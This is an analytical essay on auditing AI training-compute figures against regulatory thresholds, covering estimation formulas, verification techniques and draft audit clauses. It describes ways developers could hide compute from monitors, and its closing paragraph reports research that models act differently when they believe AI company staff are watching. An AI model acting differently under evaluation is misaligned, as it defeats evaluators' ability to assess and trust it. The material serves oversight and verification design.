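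N and L are easy to find in a company's records. H needs more care because a chip works faster on numbers stored with fewer digits. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, peaks at 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). The EU counts operations equally in every format, so the developer has to use the peak for the format it trained in. Using the wrong peak can halve or double the result, but this is an application error, which a verifier can find by recalculating.

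U, the utilisation rate, is the hardest to establish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the study for the Commission's research centre, reports that language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. In one example, the Commission takes a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes 50% utilisation. The result is 6.5 × 10^23 operations. It would have been 2.6 × 10^23 at 20% utilisation and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%.

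### The formula that starts from the model

The architecture-based formula for a typical large language model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes during training. If the model processes the same text twice, those tokens count twice.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass calculates how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. This takes about four operations per parameter, two to carry the error signal back through the model and two to calculate the parameter's own adjustment. Parameters that the developer freezes don't need the last two, so they need about four operations instead of six. For the Commission's example of a model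 with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward P. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token, putting the full trillion in the formula would overstate the compute tenfold.

The formula also omits attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the text. Attention takes more compute as texts get longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. This 6% understatement comes from the method, since P and D are both correct.

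The error could be larger for a model trained mostly on very long texts. The Commission tries to exclude such cases by limiting the formula to models with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of input tokens. As worded, this condition excludes practically nothing, because modern models have billions of parameters and a twelfth of a 131,000-token input is only about 11,000. The paper that the guidelines cite for the formula applies the test to the model's width, the number of values that represent each token, which is much smaller than the parameter count.

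### How far the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had enough published detail to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs must have been much further apart.

These figures measure how much the two methods disagree. Nobody had a true count for any of the 23 models, so the error of each method is unknown. The figures also rely on published details, and a developer with complete logs should be able to estimate more accurately. Still, the EU guidelines permit both methods, and a typical gap between them can exceed the 30% margin the guidelines allow.

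Whether the margin covers the other estimate depends on which figure the developer reports. Suppose one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, which is 1.4 times as much. If the developer reports the lower figure, the margin reaches up to 1.04 × 10^25, which excludes the other estimate. If it reports the higher figure, the margin reaches down to 7.8 × 10^24, which just includes the other estimate. The lower figure also keeps the model below the EU's threshold. A developer that had calculated both would struggle to claim that the lower one was its best judgement, but the guidelines don't require it to calculate both.

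Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and their geometric mean, the square root of their product. When the two estimates are 1.4 times apart, the mean differs from each by a factor of about 1.18. Reporting both would help a regulator spot mistakes, but the mean is not necessarily closer to the truth. If one estimate is right and the other rests on a bad input, the mean is less accurate than the right estimate. Erben and colleagues also suggest that a regulator could treat an implausibly large gap, for instance more than tenfold, as evidence of non-compliance, but a developer that understated its compute by half would fall well below that threshold.

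### Utilisation and the 10^26 threshold

A developer in an invented example trains a model on 30,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At full speed, the chips would perform

30,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × 989 × 10^12 = 2.31 × 10^26 operations

The training compute is 9.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation and 1.04 × 10^26 at 45%. It reaches the Illinois law's threshold of 10^26 at 43.3%, and both 40% and 45% are ordinary rates for language models. If a developer assumed 40% instead of measuring utilisation, a verifier could confirm every other number and still not know whether the law applied.

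Engineers use the word "utilisation" for at least three different readings, which would give very different results in this example:

| Reading | What it measures | Value | Resulting compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy time | Share of the time that the chip is running any program | 98% | 2.26 × 10^26 |
| Hardware FLOP utilisation | Operations the chip performs, as a share of its peak | 53% | 1.22 × 10^26 |
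| Model FLOP utilisation | Operations that training the model requires, as a share of peak | 40% | 9.2 × 10^25 |

Monitoring software usually reports "GPU utilisation" (GPUs are the chips that most developers train on) as the share of time a chip is busy. This is the wrong input for the formula because a chip counts as busy even while it waits for data. A chip can therefore show 98% utilisation while performing less than half of its possible operations. The Commission's guidelines define U only as "the average percentage of GPU utilisation", which a reader could easily take to mean busy time. Erben and colleagues define it as throughput, the work completed per second as a share of the theoretical maximum.

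A compute figure calculated from busy time is too high, so a developer hoping to stay under a threshold is unlikely to use one. The greater risk is probably that an auditor would check an honest figure against one calculated from busy time and conclude that the developer had hidden more than half of its compute.

Model FLOP utilisation gives the formula the right kind of input, but it is a poor check on the other formula. Developers calculate it from the number of tokens that the model processes per second:

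U = (6 × P × D / L) / (N × H)

If U in the hardware-based formula comes from this calculation, N, L and H all cancel, leaving 6 × P × D. The two estimates then agree exactly, even if the developer has misreported P or D. A verifier who sees two matching figures should therefore ask where the utilisation came from. The gaps among the 23 models suggest that at least some estimates used a utilisation figure from another source, possibly an assumption.

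### The true figure depends on what counts

Hardware FLOP utilisation can be measured from the chips alone, so it is a more independent check. But it counts every operation, including those the EU count excludes.

The 53% in the table is higher than the 40% because of recomputation. To save memory, the chips discard intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a hypothetical example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. That ratio may be high, because repeating the whole forward pass once adds two operations to the usual six, which brings the total to about 1.33 times the declared amount. Reaching 1.5 would take further repetition or other redundant work.

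The EU leaves recomputation out of its compute count, so a developer can correctly declare 9 × 10^24 operations even if a perfect counter on every chip shows 1.2 × 10^25.

Abandoned work and synthetic data also create a gap between the legal figure and the chips' total. In another invented example, a developer's chips do the following work, in units of 10^24 operations:

| Work | Performed by the chips | EU count | EU count without synthetic data |
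|---|---|---|---|
| Main run and fine-tuning | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Recomputation | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded examples | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15.3 | 10.3 | 8.8 |

The chips performed about 50% more operations than the EU figure, though nobody made a mistake. The last column matters because Erben and colleagues recommended excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They reasoned that the data can train other models too, and that auditors would struggle to tell which data were synthetic and what had produced them. The Commission instead followed the AI Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. This model is above the EU's threshold under the Commission's definition but would be below it under the one Erben and colleagues recommended.

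The Commission's list leaves some cases unclear. Engineers sometimes abandon a stretch of training, return to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue with different settings. The abandoned stretch could count as a failed experiment, which the EU leaves out, or as part of the effort that produced the model. Hardware failures also force developers to repeat work, but this matters less. During Llama 3's training, chips failed about every three hours, which by one estimate reduced model FLOP utilisation by only about 1%.

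To establish the truth, an auditor therefore needs a measurement of what the chips did and a way to separate the work that counts from the work that does not.

### What could measure the operations

| Evidence | What it could establish | State of development in late 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters and cluster logs | Chip-hours, and operations performed | Companies already collect much of it | Access to confidential records |
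| Power sensors outside the chip | Whether training is under way | Tests on single chips and simulated data centres | Sensors at each site |
| Re-running sampled segments | Whether the declared training took place | Tests on fine-tuning and on finished models | Extra compute and secure access to the model |
| Accounting for a data centre's capacity | A limit on undeclared work at that site | Proposals, with some parts under test | Checking all other work at the site |
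| Signed counts from hardware | A total that the developer cannot alter | Designs | New or modified hardware |

### Chip counters and cluster logs

Cluster logs record which chips worked on which job and for how long, and counters on the chips record activity such as power draw and memory use. With both, a developer could measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Erben and colleagues want developers to keep utilisation logs for the whole run, but not necessarily to submit the logs of every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so the individual records are messy, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead. That would save a lot of work, but an auditor could test an average only by sampling the records behind it.

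If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing and performance records can independently confirm N and L, much as a supplier's delivery records could have exposed the breast implant maker PIP. The records give only an upper limit on the compute. They help less if the developer owns the data centre or belongs to the same corporate group as the cloud company, and a developer could also split a run between several providers. Roughly three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it harder for an EU regulator to demand the records.

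Kimpson and colleagues point out a more basic weakness, which is that the counters run on hardware the operator controls, and the tamper-resistant systems needed to trust them do not yet exist. Logs are good for ruling out careless errors but much less reliable when a developer is willing to falsify them.

### Power sensors

A power meter outside the chip avoids this problem because the operator can't change its readings with software. Every operation uses energy, so it seems possible to work out the number of operations from the total energy used.

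Kimpson and colleagues tried estimating compute from power use on A100 chips and found that it works poorly. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a roughly 25-fold difference that depended mostly on the number format. An operator could declare energy-intensive operations, run them more efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work. In the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. Additional checks, including re-running the declared work, reduced the limit to 0.059, or about 6% of capacity. The worst case assumes an operator who exploits every uncertainty at once, so the meter would still be a useful rough check for an honest developer.

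Power readings are better at showing what kind of work is running. In training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that tracks this rhythm for a whole data centre. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. Real data centres may be noisier than the simulation.

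Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its normal declared work, so that any unfamiliar pattern would raise an alarm. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among other work, typically within three seconds. But an operator could defeat it by secretly running training while the verifier was recording the normal pattern. Adding 18 training samples to the 340 that set the alarm level made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely, without raising any false alarm that would reveal the problem.

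Neither method counts operations. They could help show that a developer has not left out a whole training run, but they could not show whether a declared figure of 9.2 × 10^25 operations should be 1.04 × 10^26.

### Re-running parts of the training

During training, developers regularly save snapshots of the model's parameters. A verifier can load one snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training with the same data and settings, and check that the result matches the next snapshot. Repeating the whole run from scratch would not allow the same check, because runs that start from different random parameters end with different, equally valid models (*SciCheck*, 2026).

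This is closer to a reference measurement than anything else available, because the verifier directly tests the inputs to 6 × P × D: how many parameters are active and how many tokens each stretch of training uses. The verifier can also check that the chain of snapshots begins with random parameters and ends with the model the developer released. If the developer left out a phase of fine-tuning, the last snapshot would not match the released model.

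A developer might cheat by presenting stretches from different runs as one continuous run, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls "glue-ing". An auditor could guard against this by running tests that take little compute on every stretch and fully re-running a few. The number of stretches to re-run depends on how much cheating the mandate needs to rule out. In the 30,000-chip example, re-running 1% of the training would take about 27,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for 27 days. That would add little to the developer's bill but would be a large expense for an audit firm.

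Chips add many numbers in parallel and round as they go, so the same calculation can give slightly different results if they add the numbers in a different order. A verifier comparing results can accept small differences, but that leaves some room to hide changes. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that the rounding is predictable if the verifier knows the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chip was processing together. Software running on ordinary processors exactly reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip. The main exception was a few programs for compressed models, whose results varied from run to run. Cankaya tested finished models producing outputs but did not test training, which adds the backward pass and constant communication between chips.

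Secrecy is another obstacle, because the verifier needs the model, data and training code, which developers guard closely. Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested a way around this for fine-tuning in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026). The company records digital fingerprints of intermediate results during training. A sealed area of a processor later repeats randomly chosen blocks of the computation and reports only whether they match, so the client never sees the model. This added modest overhead. Purely mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the model add far more, up to 15 minutes for a single token from a medium-sized model. Nobody has yet shown that the block method works for a full-scale main training run. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that re-running samples for international verification was one to five years away.

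Re-running also misses compute that doesn't update the model's parameters. If the developer spent 1.5 × 10^24 operations generating synthetic data, the verifier would see the finished data but not the operations used to make it or the examples the developer discarded. That work counts under the EU's definition, so an auditor would need logs to find it.

### Accounting for the whole data centre

A verifier can also add up everything the data centre did and check whether enough capacity remains for undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

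In the 30,000-chip example, 64.8 million chip-hours were available. Suppose re-run samples confirm that the declared training used 60 million of them at 40% utilisation, which comes to 8.5 × 10^25 operations. The other 4.8 million could have added at most 1.7 × 10^25 operations at full speed, for a total just above the 10^26 threshold. At a more realistic 60% utilisation, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25. Leaving 7% of the chip-hours unexplained is therefore enough, at least in theory, to leave open whether the total exceeded the threshold. To settle the question, the verifier would have to identify some of that time as repairs or other customers' work.

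The main difficulty is checking work that a developer declares as separate from a training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre to serve customers while the whole facility is training one model. A developer could also present parts of one large run as several unrelated runs. Recomputation also complicates the count, since the chips may perform far more operations than are declared.

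*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check operators' claims about the work they ran. The verifier records a fingerprint and timestamp for all data entering and leaving the data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This would make it much harder to pass off invented customer work as real, but it would not detect compute at data centres the verifier does not know about.

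### Signed counts from the hardware

The closest equivalent to a stack monitor would be a meter built into each chip that counts operations and signs the total with a secret key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can read the data and instructions going in and out. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the key. The processors could combine their records and certify that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations without revealing the exact figure, which is nearly all a regulator would need to enforce a threshold.

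*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sketches a way to track a model's operation count across a large cluster. Each chip would pass on its running total along with its results, and the log would also record data arriving from outside. Otherwise a developer could do half the training elsewhere, bring in the partly trained model and restart the count from zero. The log for a million separate sources would take only about 30 megabytes.

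The hardware is the obstacle. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) listed on-chip compute metering among the mechanisms that do not yet exist "at governance grade". Any such system would also take years to reach most of the chips developers use, unless manufacturers could add it to existing ones.

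A secure meter would count every hardware operation, including recomputation and failed experiments, so the developer would still have to label each job and an auditor would have to check the labels. The meter would make the total very hard to falsify, but the disputed part of the legal figure would still depend on documents.

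## How to write an audit mandate that demands accuracy

Legislators can require an accurate compute figure without waiting for a secure meter in every chip. Rules in other fields already contain most of the clauses they would need, though no single rule has them all. For an audit of a developer's declared training compute, the table below pairs clauses that require only conformity with clauses that require accuracy. The wording and numbers are illustrative, not the text of any law.

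| Part of the mandate | Conformity version | Accuracy version |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The auditor shall state whether the developer followed its documented method. | The auditor shall also state whether the figure is within the tolerance, or that the evidence does not support an opinion. |
| Quantity | Training compute means the computing power used for training. | Training compute means the operations in the listed categories. The developer shall record every category separately, including those that do not count. |
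| Tolerance | The estimate shall be accurate to 30% in the developer's best judgement. | The true quantity shall not exceed the reported figure by more than 10%, at 95% confidence. |
| Reference | The auditor shall review the calculation and supporting records. | The auditor shall re-run at least 59 random segments of the training and account for the data centre's remaining chip-hours. |
| Back-check | The auditor shall maintain a quality review procedure. | An assessor whom the regulator chooses and pays shall repeat part of the tests in every audit. |
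| Misleading method | The auditor shall report departures from the method. | The auditor shall tell the regulator within seven days if the method, correctly followed, gives a figure outside the tolerance. |
| Wrong figure | The developer shall remedy departures before the next audit. | The developer shall correct the figure, and its duties run from the day the true quantity crossed the threshold. |

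### An opinion on the number

The auditors in *Simon* had certified that the accounts "present fairly" the company's position, so the jury could consider whether that was true. A compute auditor should likewise sign an opinion on the accuracy of the figure, in addition to the usual opinion on the method.

It is easy to draft a clause that only seems to require accuracy. Two bills in the US House of Representatives would have the government license "independent verification organizations" to examine AI developers. The earlier one, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would have the lead auditor certify that the auditor's own report "is accurate and does not omit any material information". An auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its method for counting compute, and sign the certificate,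 even if the count was half the true figure.

The auditor must also be free to give no opinion. If a developer has lost the logs, an auditor forced to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate" will guess. But the lack of an opinion needs to have a consequence for the developer, or developers will have a reason to keep poor logs. American power plants with unreliable monitors have to report high substitute values, and a regulator could similarly presume that a model is over the threshold if the auditor gives no opinion on it. The June draft would only require the auditor to describe any material limits on access.

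### A definition an auditor can apply

The later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". But it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. These changes may use no training compute. The bill directs the Commerce Department to write criteria for such modifications and lets it raise the threshold, but does not direct it to decide whether synthetic data or recomputation counts.

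The EU's list of what counts is much better, though the Commission warns that it may change. A ledger with one line for each category of work would make changes manageable. If the EU stopped counting synthetic data, for example, the auditor could leave out that line and add up the rest without repeating the tests.

Developers also need to know which definition applies to them. The simplest rule is to use the one in force when the main run began. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, an increase in the threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations.

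### A tolerance with a confidence level

The EU's 30% margin is hard to test because it doesn't specify how often estimates must fall within it. Suppose two developers' estimates have normally distributed errors centered on the truth, with standard deviations of 15% and 30%. The first developer's estimates will be within 30% of the truth about 95% of the time and the second's about 68% of the time, yet both developers could sincerely describe their estimates as accurate to within 30%.

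The sample clause therefore states a confidence level. It also limits only understatement, because a developer near a threshold gains from understating compute, while overstating it does little harm to others. The 10% tolerance is a placeholder. It matches the pass mark for sulphur dioxide monitors, and a developer with complete logs should be able to keep its error well below 30%. But a tolerance should reflect the error of the reference measurement, which researchers have not yet established for a full-scale training run, so a regulator should run pilots before choosing a number.

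### Figures near the threshold

Even with a 10% tolerance, a developer could report 9.2 × 10^25 for a model that used 1.01 × 10^26, just over the Illinois threshold. A better rule is for the regulator to compare the upper end of the error range with the threshold:

upper end = reported figure × (1 + margin)

For a threshold of 10^26, this gives:

| Reported figure | Margin | Upper end | Regulator's presumption |
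|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 × 10^25 | 30% | 1.20 × 10^26 | Over |
| 9.2 × 10^25 | 10% | 1.01 × 10^26 | Over |
| 9.2 × 10^25 | 5% | 9.7 × 10^25 | Under |
| 7.5 × 10^25 | 30% | 9.8 × 10^25 | Under |

This gives developers a reason to measure accurately. With a 30% margin, the presumption applies to any figure above about 7.7 × 10^25. A developer with a figure of 9.2 × 10^25 can avoid it by showing that its margin is below 8.7%. The auditor must confirm the margin, because otherwise any developer near the threshold could claim to be accurate to 1%.

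The drawback is that some models under the threshold will be presumed to be over it. A lawmaker who finds that too harsh could attach a lighter consequence to the presumption. For example, a figure in the uncertain band might trigger only the compute audit, and the full safety duties would apply if the audit found that the model was over the threshold.

The rule also works only if developers declare figures below the threshold, which neither the EU's notification duty nor the Illinois law requires. A duty to declare anything above half the threshold would cover the whole band and leave a margin for developers whose estimates are less accurate than they think.

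### Re-running a random sample

The reference measurement most directly aimed at a declared training run is to load saved snapshots and repeat parts of it. The auditor needs to re-run only a sample. Suppose that a developer divides the run into equal segments and misreports a share f of them, and that the auditor re-runs n segments at random. Each re-run has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, so

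chance of catching at least one misreported segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 5% and n is 59, the chance is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. If f is 1%, the auditor needs 299 segments for the same chance.

The calculation concerns the share of misreported segments, but a mandate needs to limit the error in the total. If a developer declares 40% utilisation, chips running at peak speed could perform at most 2.5 times the declared operations. Each misreported segment can therefore hide at most 1.5 times what the developer declared for it. To hide 30% of the reported total, the developer would have to misreport at least 20% of the segments (30 ÷ 1.5).

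| Hidden compute, as a share of the reported total | Smallest share of segments misreported | Re-runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 6.7% | 44 |
| 7.5% | 5% | 59 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 89 |

So 59 clean re-runs would support the 10% tolerance in the sample clause with something to spare, as far as the reported training is concerned. The result depends on several assumptions:

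- **The developer reported every run.** This is the most important assumption. The auditor draws the sample from the developer's own list, so a run that is missing from the list has no chance of selection, and even thousands of clean re-runs are no evidence about it.
- The auditor chooses segments at random, after the developer has handed over digital fingerprints of all the snapshots. A developer who knew the choice earlier could tidy up those segments.
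- A re-run always exposes a misreported segment. If it does so only 80% of the time, a 5% share of bad segments behaves like 4%, and the auditor needs 74 re-runs instead of 59.
- The segments are equal in size. If they are not, the auditor should weight the draw by chip-hours from an outside record. Weighting it by declared operations would steer the sample away from the segments that the developer understated.
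- Someone other than the developer has confirmed the number of chips, the running time and the number format. The limit of 2.5 times depends on all of them.

Because of the first assumption, the sample clause also requires the auditor to account for the data centre's remaining chip-hours. Re-running cannot find private synthetic data either, so the auditor has to check the logs for the work of generating it.

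An audit needs about the same number of re-runs however finely the developer divides the run, so shorter segments reduce the compute it uses. In the earlier example of 30,000 chips running for 90 days, 10,000 segments would last about 13 minutes each. Re-running 59 of them would take 0.6% of the original compute, or about 380,000 chip-hours. With only 1,000 segments, it would take 5.9%. Shorter segments need more storage, however, since the developer would have to save the model every 13 minutes.

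### Back-checks by a second assessor

In Gujarat, engineers re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, so an auditor who invented ten reports had only an 11% chance that none would be checked. The same percentage would not work for AI, because there are so few developers. If ten companies had one audit each and the regulator back-checked two, an auditor who filed one false report would have an 80% chance of avoiding a check.

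The second assessor should repeat part of every audit. If the first auditor had wrongly passed 30% of the segments it re-ran, repeating nine of them, chosen at random, would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one wrong pass. The second assessor should also use a different method for some of the work, such as starting from the data centre's electricity and job records, because two assessors who work from the same incomplete list will agree while missing the same items.

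The June draft comes closest to requiring this, by letting the regulator order extra audits to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the regulator would decide case by case, so auditors could not be sure their work would be checked. The clause also does not require a different firm to do the extra audit.

Who pays for the second assessor also matters. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, researchers from more than two dozen organisations propose that someone other than the audited company pay for the more demanding audits (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026). Carbon markets have found this hard to agree on. Some participants in ICVCM's working group thought that contracts between crediting programmes and verifiers could improve efficiency and perceptions of impartiality, but the group recorded this as an observation, not a recommendation.

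### When the method itself misleads

Carbon verifiers had no clear channel for reporting that an approved formula gave absurd baselines. The certifier of the PIP breast implants had a duty to act on warning signs, but could argue for years about whether it had seen one. A mandate for auditing AI compute should therefore specify what counts as a warning sign and where the auditor should report it.

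A workable warning sign would be a gap between compute calculated from the chips and compute calculated from the model's size. The auditor would have to do both calculations, remove excluded work such as recomputation, and compare the results. The utilisation figure in the chip-based calculation would have to come from hardware counters, because one derived from the number of tokens would make the two results agree automatically. If they differed by more than the tolerance, the auditor would have to find the reason or report the gap. Because the comparison would be compulsory, the auditor could not excuse missing a gap by saying that nobody had opened the relevant file.

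The American bills contain deadlines that drafters could borrow. Under the June draft, an auditor who learned that an earlier finding was no longer valid would have seven days to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Neither duty would require an auditor to report that a prescribed counting method had been wrong from the start.

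The regulator should publish its decision on the method by a deadline and apply any correction to every developer that used it. It should also promise not to penalise the auditor for the report, because firms that depend on a licence will hesitate to criticise the body that grants it.

### Correction, and who answers for a wrong figure

A wrong figure should be corrected whether or not anyone is to blame. If a model was over the threshold, its developer's duties should run from the date it crossed, even if the mistake was innocent, as they do when the European Commission classifies a model that a provider failed to notify. But fines should depend on what the developer knew or should have known.

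Liability for auditors is harder. The FRONTIER Act would require the regulator to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the auditor showed that it had found the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. The June draft had no such exception. Both versions would judge auditors by results, so an auditor could lose its licence even after carrying out a plan the regulator had approved. ICVCM's participants, by contrast, wanted carbon verifiers not to be held responsible for errors that the methodology caused.

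A compute audit needs something in between. Even an auditor who does everything correctly at 95% confidence will miss up to one in 20 developers who misreport at the level the test is designed to catch, so revoking a licence after one miss would punish bad luck. It seems fairer to make auditors liable for skipping a required test, ignoring a warning sign or signing an opinion they did not believe. Regulators could also use back-checks to look for patterns. An auditor who works correctly has less than a 2% chance of missing four or more such cases out of 20, though it may take many years to collect 20 cases.

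Auditors may refuse even this much liability, a worry shared in ICVCM's working group. About ten firms carried out 99% of verifications under the Clean Development Mechanism in a recent reporting period, so losing a few would matter. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow established best practice. Liability would then depend on procedure again, which is acceptable if the procedure includes comparing the figure with an outside measurement.

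### What published proposals would test

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of a developer's safety and security. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence about training | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | The company's own statements | Undisclosed runs, any deliberate concealment |
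| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its chips | Undisclosed runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Detailed logs, and compute accounting backed by cryptographic proof | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

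All four levels include some testing of facts. Even at Level 1, auditors probe the model for dangerous capabilities, but they rely on documents and written statements for what happened during training. At Level 2 they rely mainly on direct evidence and reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations, though they still assume the company isn't deceiving them. They would expect to discover a large undisclosed training run only at Level 3. At that level they could conclude, for example, that compute accounting "confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", which is an opinion on a fact.

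Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, so the audits they want soonest would not catch an omitted run. In January 2026 they thought Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but that Level 3 might be ready by early 2027 with enough investment. A compute audit would need only the part of Level 3 that concerns one number, which may be achievable sooner than continuous access to a whole company.

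They also want an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit body to oversee them, modelled on the one that inspects American financial auditors. The body would improve accuracy only if it repeated some of the auditors' tests as well as reviewing their files.

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of audit. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly conformity audit, as in Illinois, of whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate, with access to unredacted records at any time. Organisations applying for a licence would have to propose benchmarks and metrics, so the assessment would probably involve testing. But the bill defines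 "adequate" as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, which no reference measurement can determine.

Neither audit covers the compute count. The spending figures could still help a regulator, who would have reason to question a company that spent $10 billion on AI but declared no model near the threshold. The bill would also bar states from imposing similar audit duties, including Illinois's. The latest step listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July 2026.

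### Secrecy, cost and scarce expertise

Re-running training would give an auditor access to a developer's most valuable secrets. Some of the industry has objected to the June draft, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". But an auditor can work on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows. Scher and Thiergart also suggest re-running work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and argue that physical access can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet.

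The published result can be as short as "The model is below 10^26 operations at 95% confidence", which reveals almost nothing sensitive. The regulator needs the unredacted report, because it cannot organise a back-check from a redacted one. It may not get that report in Illinois, where DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see it.

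Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the 59 re-runs would cost about $1.1 million, compared with $194 million for the original run. A developer covered by the Illinois audit has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the re-runs would cost at most about 0.2% of that. Desai warns that expensive assurance could exclude smaller firms, but limiting full re-runs to figures near a threshold would mostly avoid this, since small firms rarely train models that large.

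The shortage of qualified people is more serious. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies and thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A compute audit needs a narrower team than an audit of a whole company. It mainly needs engineers who can read cluster logs and restart a training run, but AI developers compete for the same engineers. A regulator could employ one small team to do the back-checks for every developer, which would use scarce people better than having each audit firm build its own.

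Close access also risks making auditors less independent. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that this was a recipe for "cultural capture", and Chiodo expects embedded auditors to become friends with the staff they are judging. Back-checks by a second outside team on a brief visit would provide some protection, because the first auditor's friendships wouldn't affect the second team's result.

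### Where a conformity audit is the better choice

A mandate should demand accuracy only for quantities that someone can measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. An audit of safeguards against catastrophes is therefore more honest if it checks whether the company ran its promised tests and acted on the results.

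In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and tend to answer AI company employees more cautiously. The effect was small on average, but it resembles how the diesel cars behaved differently in the laboratory. Until evaluators can rule it out, an accuracy opinion on a model's behaviour would rest on a reference measurement that, unlike a compute count, the model can influence.

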